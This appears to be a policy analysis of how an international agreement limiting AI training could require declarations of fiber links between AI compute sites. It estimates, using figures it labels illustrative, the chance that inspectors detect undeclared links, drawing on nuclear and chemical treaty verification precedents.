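*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires governments to declare every group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one networked cluster if they share a site, if the total bandwidth between their host computers is more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work together.

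Suppose a company has 10 H100s in one building and 10 in another. If the connection between the buildings is slow and the two groups work separately, the company does not have to declare either group. If the connection is faster than 25 gigabits per second, the 20 chips count as one cluster, which the company must declare.

MIRI chose 25 gigabits per second because almost no home or office has an internet connection that fast, while AI data centers use much faster ones. The original definition counted only computing power. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that someone could still have trained a model in secret by spreading the work over thousands of small groups of chips, each below the limit. The amendment added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, as much as 16 H100s have. In MIRI's simulations, the memory limit nearly doubled the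 cost of such a scheme and increased the number of groups needed fivefold.

The amendment did not change the wording about connections, which already covers almost any link between two large sites. A single 800-gigabit wavelength has 32 times the stated bandwidth. Two sites joined by such a link would count as one cluster, and the government's register would have to include the "associated interconnects" of the cluster's chips, which is the closest the draft comes to requiring anyone to declare a link.

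### What the wording leaves open

The draft does not specify what a register should include about an interconnect, such as its endpoints, fiber strands or capacity. It is also unclear whether the limit of 25 gigabits per second applies to a connection's capacity or its actual traffic. If it applies to capacity, two data centers with ordinary 100-gigabit internet connections might count as one cluster even if competing companies own them.

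A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would have covered machines "transitively connected" at more than 300 gigabits per second, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. If site A has a fast enough connection to B, and B to C, all three count as one cluster. The cluster also had to exceed 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A company with two sites of 60,000 H100s each would therefore have had to report them only if a fast enough link connected them.

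The rule was ambiguous because the connection had to be "data center networking", and an owner might have argued that long-distance fiber did not qualify. The executive order behind it used a threshold of 100 gigabits per second (Mayer Brown, 2024). Under the order, owners had to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power, but not list its links. The order ended in January 2025, before the rule was final.

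MIRI's draft places no duties on carriers, other fiber owners or makers of optical equipment. Its supply-chain tracking covers companies that sell chips and servers. Its technical body could measure network traffic at declared sites and restrict bandwidth, but only the site would have to cooperate. The draft protects whistleblowers, including contractors and suppliers, and cancels confidentiality clauses that would silence them. A carrier's employee could therefore report a false declaration, but would not have to.

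This gap matters less for MIRI's plan than it would for an agreement with per-site caps. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations at sites of any size and has inspectors monitor the chips directly. By the draft's figures, 10,000 H100s would reach that limit in about 28 hours, so a large site could break the rule without a link to another site.

Other proposals have a similar gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include a register of chip locations, five include limits on bandwidth or delay, and two require companies that rent out computing power to check their customers. None of the paper's categories covers carriers or fiber links, although the paper groups similar policies together and could have left out a detail.

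*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that internet providers could look for data transfers typical of distributed training, but warns that competent adversaries might defeat this. Such monitoring might help detect low-communication training over the public internet, but it would not reveal a private link.

### Who would report

Four kinds of companies know something about a link, and none of them necessarily knows everything.

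| Reporter | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Both ends, capacity, purpose | Exact path of leased fiber |
| Data center operator | Strands that enter the building | Where the strands lead |
| Carrier or other fiber owner | Customer, strands, path | Capacity of dark fiber, path beyond its own network |
| Equipment maker | Buyer, model, serial numbers | Where the buyer installs the equipment |

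The site owner should have the main duty to declare, because only it can describe the whole link and its purpose. The other parties should file directly with the authority so that the owner cannot edit their reports.

Scher and Thiergart's proposal to monitor the supply chain for cables and other connecting equipment lends some support to including equipment makers. However, their aim is to make sure that approved low-speed cables inside a data center are not secretly faster.

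The duty to declare should apply to anyone who owns or controls the fiber, since a company's private network may not legally count as a carrier. But if one company owns both sites and the cable between them, all three reports come from that company and aren't independent. The authority would then need reports from outsiders, such as the equipment maker and the contractor that spliced the cable.

### What would trigger a report

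The simplest rule would require operators to report any fiber link with an endpoint at a declared AI site. This would keep the number of reports manageable, because an operator with no fiber at such a site would usually have nothing to file.

Carriers should have to report any connection with a declared site at one or both ends. If they reported only connections with declared sites at both ends, they would leave out every strand that stops at an exchange building on the way. The first carrier should name the next company or building on the path, and the authority should be able to require a report from there. Carriers would need the addresses of declared sites, but not their computing power.

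A declaration threshold based on lit capacity would be hard to set. At 300 gigabits per second, the 16-terabit update for a one-trillion-parameter model takes 53 seconds, which is too slow for a run that synchronizes every five seconds. At 25 gigabits per second, it takes almost 11 minutes. Either threshold would therefore catch the links that conventional training needs, but would miss a run that reduced its traffic 500-fold, to an average of about 6.4 gigabits per second. A threshold low enough to catch that run would also cover many office internet connections.

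Lit capacity is also a poor reporting trigger for dark fiber because the carrier usually can't see it, whereas strand count is easier to report. A sensible rule might require carriers to report every strand reserved for one customer, lit or dark, and other services once the customer's total at a site exceeds 300 gigabits per second. The threshold applies to the total because a large link can consist of many small circuits.

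Distance should affect how much detail an operator reports, not whether it has to report. Links under 100 kilometers might need a full entry because joint training is most efficient at that range. Exempting longer links would leave out networks like Epoch AI's 4,800-kilometer design.

### A sample entry

The entry below describes a hypothetical link between two declared sites. The owner leases six fiber pairs and has lit four of them with equipment like Meta's.

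| Field | Site owner's entry | Who else would report it |
|---|---|---|
| Link number | L-0412 | Carrier, both data center operators |
| Ends | Site 07, panel 14; Site 12, panel 3 | Carrier, both data center operators |
| Fiber owner and customer | Carrier's name; customer's legal name and parent company | Carrier |
| Fiber length | 62 km, no amplifier huts | Carrier |
| Strands held | 12, leased until 2041 | Carrier |
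| Strands lit | 8, since March 3, 2027 | Both data center operators |
| Transceivers | 512 at 800 Gbit/s, with serial numbers | Equipment maker |
| Lit capacity | 204.8 Tbit/s in each direction | Nobody, but the authority can calculate it |
| Highest capacity with 2026 equipment | About 460 Tbit/s in each direction | Nobody, but the authority can calculate it |
| Purpose | Model training and backups | Nobody |
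| Plans for the next six months | Light the other four strands | Equipment maker, if it has the order |

Suppose the owner does not declare this link. The carrier's report would still list 12 strands between the two sites, which alone would identify both ends. The data center operators would report eight lit strands that match no declared link, showing that the strands are in use, which the carrier might not know. The equipment maker's list would include 512 transceivers that the owner has not assigned to any link, from which the capacity could be calculated.

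The equipment maker's report is the weakest of the three because the owner could say the transceivers are spares. It becomes more useful if inspectors can ask to see the spares.

The link number would save the authority a lot of work matching company names, which may belong to subsidiaries, and panel labels, which each company writes differently. The owner could get the number before ordering the fiber, and carriers and data center operators could refuse to connect strands that lack one.

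Each reporter should also certify that its list is complete. Otherwise, a company that left out a link could still claim that everything it reported was true. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's method for monitoring traffic similarly requires the operator to attest that its software accounts for every connection.

### Chemical and nuclear precedents

Private companies already make detailed declarations under arms control treaties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies report to their own governments, which report to the treaty's international organization. The United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply. Many countries also have an agreement with the IAEA called the Additional Protocol, which requires them to declare more about their nuclear activities than their older agreements did.

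| Arrangement | What it covers | First report | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Chip clusters above 16 H100s | Within 120 days | At least every 90 days; 14 days' notice before moving chips |
| US proposed rule of 2024 | Clusters above about 100,000 H100s | Quarterly | Every quarter, with plans for the next six months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical plants above set quantities | Within 30 days | Yearly, for past and planned activity |
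| Additional Protocol | Nuclear sites, related manufacturing, exports of listed equipment | Within 180 days | Yearly by May 15; exports every quarter |

The chemical treaty sets lower reporting thresholds for more dangerous chemicals. For most chemicals in the second-most-sensitive group, a plant must report if it handles more than one tonne in a year. For the third group, which includes chemicals with large commercial uses, the threshold is 30 tonnes of production, and the company can report its output as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. Fiber owners could similarly report the capacity of less sensitive links as ranges, which would reveal less about their business.

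The treaty also requires governments to declare the coming year's planned activities 60 days before the year starts, and to report any additional activity at least five days before it begins.

The Additional Protocol provides a model for equipment makers. For each export of listed nuclear equipment, the exporting country reports what it sent, how much, when, and where the buyer intends to use it. The IAEA can then ask the importing country to confirm the information. An AI agreement could require the same reports for coherent transceivers and amplifiers, but they would not cover equipment that a country makes for itself, as China and the United States can.

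Comparing chemical declarations also produces false alarms. Exporting and importing countries often report different quantities for the same trade, partly because they count shipments differently. An AI agreement should therefore define terms such as "lit" and "strand held" before the first reports are due.

None of these schedules is fast enough for fiber on its own. If owners reported every 90 days, a link lit the day after one report could operate for almost three months before it appeared in the next. Owners and carriers could give 14 days' notice before connecting new strands, the same notice that MIRI's draft requires for moving chips. After an emergency repair, they might have three days to report the change. Added wavelengths could wait for the quarterly report, because the declared strand count already limits how much capacity they can add.

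An owner should also keep reporting a link after switching it off. The American rule would have required a company whose cluster no longer met the threshold to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed (Federal Register, 2024). For fiber, the duty should last until someone disconnects the strands and inspectors seal them.

### Commercial secrets and sealed declarations

Carriers would object that the reports reveal their customers, and site owners would object that the reports reveal their expansion plans. The usual reply is that the authority would keep the reports confidential. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, for example, requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and agency staff can face criminal penalties for leaks.

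That reply is weaker under MIRI's draft, which requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments without filtering. Each government would therefore see reports from the other country's carriers.

Sealed declarations could reduce this problem. The carrier would write an entry, add a long random number, and run both through a standard calculation that produces a short digital fingerprint. It would submit only the fingerprint. If the authority later challenged the entry, the carrier would have to hand over the text and the random number, and the authority would repeat the calculation. Changing even one character would change the fingerprint, so the carrier could not rewrite the entry after the challenge.

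The random number prevents anyone from guessing an entry's contents. With 50 sites and 1 to 864 strands per link, there are only about a million combinations of site pair and strand count. Without the random number, a computer could test them all almost instantly.

Sealing proves when a company wrote an entry, but not that the entry is true or that the list is complete. It also prevents the authority from comparing the reports, and comparison is the main reason to have several. One solution is to seal the details and leave each site's strand totals open. If the carriers report 100 strands at Site 07 and the owner reports 88, the authority knows that 12 are missing and can open the entries for that site.

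If the totals don't match, the relevant sealed entries should be opened automatically. In MIRI's draft, each country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, and the United States and China must both agree to each one. If opening an entry also required both governments to agree, either could refuse in order to protect its own companies.

### Sabotage and military networks

A complete list of links, like a map of cable routes, could help a saboteur. MIRI's draft would give governments particular reason to worry, because it allows countries to sabotage or attack AI facilities as a last resort if they have credible evidence of a serious violation, and the declarations would show those countries where to strike.

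Countries have accepted similar risks before. In the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange the coordinates of their strategic nuclear arms, along with site diagrams, in a classified annex. A fiber declaration could reveal less, because the authority needs only a link's endpoints, length and strand count for routine comparisons. The carrier could keep the exact path and the locations of the huts in a sealed entry.

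Military networks are harder to accommodate. MIRI's draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive facilities, with less physical access for foreign inspectors, and acknowledges that other countries might consider this unfair. The nuclear precedent is weak here too, because the American version of the Additional Protocol lets the government exclude activities of direct national security significance, and the United States has among the most AI sites to declare.

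Exempting military fiber completely would leave a serious gap, because a government that wanted to break the agreement could run the link through its military. A partial exemption might be acceptable if the military reported how many of its strands enter each declared site, without naming where they go. The strands of a direct link between two declared sites must enter both, so if other reports account for every strand at the second site, no military strand from the first can end there. Inspectors would need to look more closely only at pairs of sites where both have unexplained military strands.

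### The burden on small carriers

The workload would probably be modest because so few sites are involved. If 50 declared sites had six carriers each, the carriers would file 300 reports. Even if each report took 134 hours, the FCC's estimate for its much more demanding collection on business lines, the first round would take about 40,000 hours, or 20 people working for a year. Later reports would mostly confirm that nothing had changed, which the Additional Protocol lets countries do with a simple statement.

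But small carriers should not be exempt. A spending threshold like the FCC's $5 million would be too high, because a 12-strand lease between two nearby sites could cost far less. A regional carrier may also provide part of a long route, as Midco and Aureon do between North Dakota and Chicago. The agreement could make the site owner pay for the carrier's report, since the carrier has to file it because of the owner's site.

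## Estimating the chance of finding an undeclared link

No agreement on fiber links exists yet, so there is no record of how many undeclared links inspectors found or missed. An estimate of the detection probability, the chance of finding an undeclared link within a stated time, therefore has to combine the separate kinds of evidence.

Measured rates are scarce and fit the problem poorly. The Dutch radar trial, for example, covered digging along gas pipelines, and the traceroute check on the InterTubes map could not detect private links. Most of the inputs below are therefore invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The calculation can show which assumptions matter most, but not the true chance of finding a link.

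### Combining independent signals

Suppose road permits, dig notices and satellite images would each reveal an undeclared link with an illustrative probability of 50%. If the three signals are independent, a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely. Inspectors then fail only if every signal fails:

*chance of at least one detection = 1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 87.5%*

This arithmetic is the main argument for using many imperfect methods together. Wasil and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six "largely independent" layers of verification.

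### Why fiber signals fail together

Permits, dig notices and satellite images all depend on digging, so they are not independent. If a company leases strands in an existing cable, all three are likely to miss the link.

Suppose, again for illustration, that 60% of plausible undeclared links reuse existing fiber and that the three signals together reveal only 10% of those. They still reveal 87.5% of the newly dug routes, which make up the other 40%:

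*0.4 × 87.5% + 0.6 × 10% = 41%*

The total falls by more than half, although the signals are still just as likely to reveal a new route. It also depends heavily on the share of links that reuse fiber. The total would be 64% if that share were 30%, and 18% if it were 90%. The Fiber Broadband Association expects about half of new American fiber miles to go onto existing routes, so 60% is plausible, but nobody knows the share among undeclared links.

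Adding more evidence of the same type barely helps. The table uses only illustrative inputs to compare a fourth digging-related signal with a strand inspection at both data centers.

| Evidence | New routes | Existing fiber | All links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three digging-related signals | 87.5% | 10% | 41% |
| The same, plus a fourth that reveals 50% of new routes | 94% | 10% | 44% |
| The same three, plus an inspection that reveals 80% of either kind | 97.5% | 82% | 88% |

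Signals can also fail together if one party controls them all. For example, a government may control the records of all its state-owned carriers. A satellite image or a record from a foreign landing station would then help more than another carrier's records, even if it were a weaker signal on its own.

### False alarms

A search also has to avoid accusing innocent owners. Fifty declared sites make 1,225 pairs. With an illustrative false alarm rate of 1%, a method would wrongly flag about 12 of those pairs, and each might need a site visit. If inspectors repeated the test every month and the errors were new each time, they would get almost 150 false alarms a year.

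How seriously to take a flagged pair depends on how common undeclared links are. Suppose 1% of the pairs have one, and the method flags 80% of those (both figures are illustrative). It would then flag about 10 real links along with the 12 innocent pairs, so slightly less than half of the flagged pairs would be real cases:

*(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 45%*

Adding a second, independent signal with the same error rates changes the estimates a great deal. The table also shows the estimates if only one of the 1,225 pairs has an undeclared link, which may be more realistic if most owners obey the agreement.

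| Evidence about a pair | Chance of a real link if 1% of pairs have one | Chance if only one pair has one |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1% | 0.08% |
| First signal positive | 45% | 6% |
| First positive, second negative | 14% | 1% |
| Both positive | 98% | 84% |

Inspectors gain this confidence by acting only when both signals are positive, but they would then find only 64% of the real links. If they followed up every pair with at least one positive signal, they would find 96%, but they would also have to investigate about 24 pairs with no undeclared link. The sensible compromise is to choose which pairs to investigate using a cheap signal, then check those pairs with a more intrusive method, such as an inspection.

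The second signal adds much less evidence if the same innocent event can trigger both. A household broadband project, for example, produces both dig notices and visible trenches. If half of the innocent pairs flagged by the first signal also triggered the second (again an illustrative figure), a positive second signal would raise the chance of a real link from 45% to only 56%.

A confirmed mismatch still doesn't prove that anyone cheated. The LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a cheater has to avoid detection every time, while the verifier needs to succeed only once. But it adds that a technical mismatch doesn't show whether it was deliberate.

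### Which evidence reveals which link

The two tables below rate how well each kind of evidence would reveal each of the four kinds of undeclared link. "Strong" means the evidence would probably reveal the link to inspectors who examined the right pair of sites. "Weak" means it might reveal the link or narrow the search. "None" means the link would leave little or no evidence of that kind.

With outside observation only, inspectors have public records, commercial maps, satellite images and whatever insiders or intelligence agencies tell them.

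| Evidence | New route | Leased dark fiber | Purchased wavelengths | Upgrade of a declared link | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and public works records | Strong | None | None | None | A lease or an indoor upgrade usually needs no permit |
| Carriers' public filings | None | None | None | None | They rarely describe links between particular buildings |
| Published contracts, deal announcements and route maps | Weak | Weak | Weak | None | Few name the customer and both buildings |
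| Amplifier huts | Weak | None | None | None | Short routes need none, and existing huts don't show new users |
| Equipment sales and customs data | None | None | None | None | One link is too small to affect the totals |
| Satellite and aerial imagery | Strong in open country, weak in cities | None | None | None | Only construction is visible, often for just weeks |
| Sea-cable licenses and ship tracking | Strong | Weak | None | None | Public records describe cables better than their users |
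| The data center, seen from outside | Weak | None | None | None | A trench may be visible, but strands are not |
| Whistleblowers | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Someone has to know about the link and speak up |
| Intelligence agencies | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Their success rate is secret |

With full access, inspectors can also enter the declared sites, landing stations and amplifier huts, and can demand records from carriers and equipment makers.

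| Evidence | New route | Leased dark fiber | Purchased wavelengths | Upgrade of a declared link | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and dig notices | Strong | None | None | None | Access makes the files easier to search but doesn't create new ones |
| Carrier inventories, orders and logs | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak | A private route may involve no carrier, and carriers can't measure capacity on dark fiber |
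| Leases and other contracts | Weak | Strong | Strong | None | They name the customer and endpoints but needn't change after an upgrade |
| Amplifier huts | Strong on long routes, none on short ones | Weak | None | Weak | A customer's amplifiers may stand in the carrier's hut |
| Equipment makers' and owners' records | Weak | Weak | None | Weak | A small link needs few transceivers, and carriers supply them for wavelengths |
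| Satellite and aerial imagery | Strong in open country, weak in cities | None | None | None | Access on the ground doesn't improve the images |
| Sea-cable capacity reports and landing stations | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | The reports list fiber pairs and shares of their spectrum |
| Inspection of both data centers | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong | Light tests can match a strand's two ends, but not through a carrier's equipment |
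| Whistleblowers and interviews | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | People may stay silent or lie |
| Intelligence agencies | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Agencies may not share what they know |

Among methods used from outside, every "strong" rating is in the column for new routes. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reaches a similar but broader conclusion: states can use methods such as satellite imagery to learn in broad terms what others are investing in computing and power, but detailed checks need the other side's cooperation.

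Counting the strong ratings in a column can be misleading because some of them depend on the same source. For purchased wavelengths, both strong ratings under full access rely mostly on information from the carrier. If the carrier is helping to hide the link, only weak evidence remains, and inspectors would have to trace the strands through the exchange building themselves. An undeclared link on leased dark fiber is easier to find because the inspectors' own light test does not depend on the carrier's honesty.

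### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Without access, inspectors could learn of an upgrade only from insiders or intelligence agencies. Wasil and colleagues list employees, contractors and local residents as possible insiders, although residents are unlikely to notice anything except construction. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible and estimate that governments could have them in place in less than a year.

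*Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence as three of its six layers but calls the effectiveness of all three unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

Numbers matter because each extra person is another possible source. Suppose everyone who knows about an undeclared link has an illustrative 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If people decide independently:

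*chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.99ⁿ*, where *n* is the number of people who know

With 20 people the chance is 18% in the first year, and with 200 it is 87%. Digging a new route involves far more people than leasing two strands, so the formula seems to give the highest chances for routes that are already the easiest to find. But most of a construction crew would not know the link was undeclared. Registered link numbers would help, because a technician asked to connect strands without one would know something was wrong.

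Rewards could also make each person more likely to report. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues report that three people received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, after the company agreed to a $415 million settlement. If a similar reward raised each person's chance of reporting from the illustrative 1% to 3%, the chance that at least one of 20 people reports would rise from 18% to 46%.

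The formula overestimates the chance of finding a link when everyone stays silent for the same reason, such as fear of their government. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups but not against states, partly because one country's program cannot easily reach insiders in another. Employers may also try to stop staff from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, which would give every employee a chance to talk to an inspector without seeking one out.

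Intelligence agencies have other ways to find a link, including spies and intercepted communications. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that they could look for covert AI projects the way they have looked for covert weapons programs, by first identifying the people and organizations most likely to be involved. For a link between declared sites, they would already know both buildings and their owners. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that public information reveals little about what agencies achieve when they combine all their methods, so any percentage for the chance that they would find a link is a guess.

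Human sources may remain useful as AI improves. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but also fill the world with noise and disinformation, which would make human sources more important.

Even an unreliable tip can be useful. If a tip raised the chance that a particular pair had an undeclared link from 1% to, say, 20%, one positive result from the method described earlier would then raise it to 95%. Without the tip, the same result would raise it to 45%. Inspectors could also test a tip physically, which avoids the common problem that other governments can't easily check intelligence and the agency may refuse to reveal its source.

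### How detection accumulates over time

Inspectors get more chances to find a link the longer it exists, but only if the evidence lasts. The IAEA uses safeguards to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its 2022 safeguards glossary divides detection into two parts. Selection probability is the chance that inspectors look in the right place while there is still evidence to find. Identification probability is the chance that they recognize the evidence when they look.

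Suppose the marks left by a cable plow at one spot last four weeks, and inspectors photograph the spot once at a random time in each 13-week quarter. The chance that a photograph falls within those four weeks is about 31%. If analysts recognize the marks 60% of the time (both inputs are illustrative), the detection probability is:

*31% × 60% = 18%*

Photographs taken in later quarters add almost nothing, because the marks have faded. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) similarly finds that governments would be much more likely to detect a hidden seabed data center during construction or maintenance than in normal operation, provided satellites watched the cable-laying ships and the yards where companies build such facilities.

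A strand between two sites is different because it remains in place. If each quarterly inspection has an illustrative 30% chance of revealing it, the chance rises to 76% after four visits and 94% after eight. This assumes that each visit is an independent attempt, for example because inspectors choose different panels each time. If 40% of undeclared links pass through exchange buildings that the inspectors may not enter, the overall chance would be 46% after four visits and 57% after eight, and it would never exceed 60%. Access to those buildings would then raise the chance more than any number of further visits to the data centers.

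How long inspectors have to find a link depends on how long its owner needs it. Rahman calculates that, if AI keeps improving at its recent pace, a training run longer than about four and a half months makes little sense, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. Inspectors who visit quarterly would make one or two visits in that time, giving them a 30% to 51% chance of finding the link before the run ended. If an agreement greatly slowed AI progress, the longest sensible run would be about two years, long enough for eight visits. Rahman notes that the risk of detection grows with the length of the operation, so owners would have some reason to finish sooner.

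Some evidence can also reveal a link after the run is over. A lease or permit may last for decades and could still prove a violation, but by then the owner would have the trained model. An estimated probability of detection is therefore of little use unless it specifies a time limit.

### Detection goals in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors base such time limits on how much material matters and how quickly a country could use it. The IAEA calls this amount a significant quantity, which is roughly what a country would need for one nuclear explosive. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA based its deadlines mainly on how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The fiber column in the table is illustrative.

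| Goal | Nuclear safeguards | Possible counterpart for fiber |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | One lit fiber pair, about 50 Tbit/s |
| Time allowed for detection | One month, three months or one year, depending on the material (2001) | Three months |
| Target detection probability | 20%, 50% or 90% | 90% for strands at declared sites |
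| False alarm rate | 5% or less in 2001; more recently about 1% | 1% of site pairs a year |

The IAEA uses the target probability to decide how many items to check. If a facility has *N* items, of which *D* are false, and inspectors accept a probability *β* of missing them all, the number to check is:

*n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))*

In the earlier example of a campus with 20,736 strands, inspectors would need to check about 3,620 at random for a 90% chance of including at least one of the 12 strands in a link like WhiteFibre's. About 380 checks would give a 20% chance. If the link used only a single pair, a 90% chance would take about 14,200 checks, more than two-thirds of the strands. This is another reason to seal unused panels rather than rely on samples.

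Inspectors can sample an undeclared strand and still miss the link if the strand is dark at the time. If the strand is dark during half of the visits, a sample designed for a 90% chance of detection gives only about 45%. The IAEA similarly warns that the actual detection probability can be lower than the target, because it also depends on how well the measurement works.

These percentages apply mainly to material that a country has declared. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (Arno, 2022) reports that IAEA presentations suggest the agency would set its targets for undeclared activities as a frequency of analyses and field visits. Inspectors cannot calculate the odds of finding a building that could be anywhere, as they can for a false item in a known store.

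An undeclared link between declared sites has features of both problems. Inspectors can count the strands at each end, so an agreement could reasonably require a 90% chance of finding a false entry among them. For the routes between the sites, which inspectors can't count, the agreement would do better to specify how often they must search permits, buy images and audit carriers.

Nuclear verification has an encouraging but short record. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the strongest systems for inspecting nuclear programs, limiting missiles and detecting weapon tests have had no known major failures, and they detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker earlier systems missed some violations. But even if inspectors detected three out of three attempts, the true detection probability could plausibly be as low as 37%. The record would also omit any violations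 that nobody discovered.

The IAEA aims for "credible assurances" rather than certainty. It expects the risk of early detection to deter countries, although it considers the strength of that deterrent essentially impossible to quantify. Even a modest chance of detection might be enough. If a government would lose three times as much from exposure as it would gain from successful cheating (an illustrative ratio), the expected loss from cheating outweighs the expected gain once the chance of detection exceeds 25%. If it would lose only a third as much as it would gain, the threshold would be 75%.

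Governments would therefore have to choose a target politically. War on the Rocks describes how negotiators for a nuclear test ban argued over the number of inspections, because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each side's number reflected how much uncertainty its government would accept, not a technical calculation. They never agreed, and the treaty that countries eventually signed left out underground tests.

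### The dispute over whether links are easy to find

Writers on AI policy disagree about how easily governments could notice training spread across several sites. In 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argued that the problem was manageable for now. It cited researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who said that only around a dozen companies owned enough computing power for the most advanced models. The article added that even if someone built data centers small enough to escape notice, connecting them would take huge amounts of fiber and large, easily tracked construction projects.

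Rahman rates bandwidth caps and internet traffic monitoring as weak compared with chip tracking and whistleblower programs.

These claims seem to conflict, but they concern different kinds of connection.

| Connection | Does Transformer's claim apply? | Does Rahman's claim apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Very large newly dug link | Yes | No |
| Leased dark fiber | No, because it may need no construction | No, because it is separate from the public internet |
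| Purchased wavelengths | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
| Upgrade of a declared link | No, because the work is mostly indoors | No, for the same reason |
| Ordinary internet connections with low-communication training | No | Yes |

Transformer's claim is convincing for links on the scale Meta is building, which need hundreds of fiber pairs and usually new construction. It is much weaker for a pair of leased strands, which could be enough for a trillion-parameter run. Rahman's rating is of little use for assessing private fiber of any size, because it concerns training that needs no special link. Neither source directly covers a modest link over existing fiber, for which carrier records and inspections are the best evidence.

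Rahman's concern could become more important. Transformer itself warned that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, needs fewer updates between chips and might remove the need for big fiber projects. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told the magazine that this was highly uncertain. Training over the internet has also advanced. The largest published run that Rahman lists produced a model with 72.7 billion parameters, about seven times as many as the models that startups had trained this way by mid-2025. Harack and colleagues deliberately plan for the pessimistic case, in which training across many sites works almost as well as training at one. The closer reality is to that case, the more an agreement would have to rely on tracking chips instead of links.
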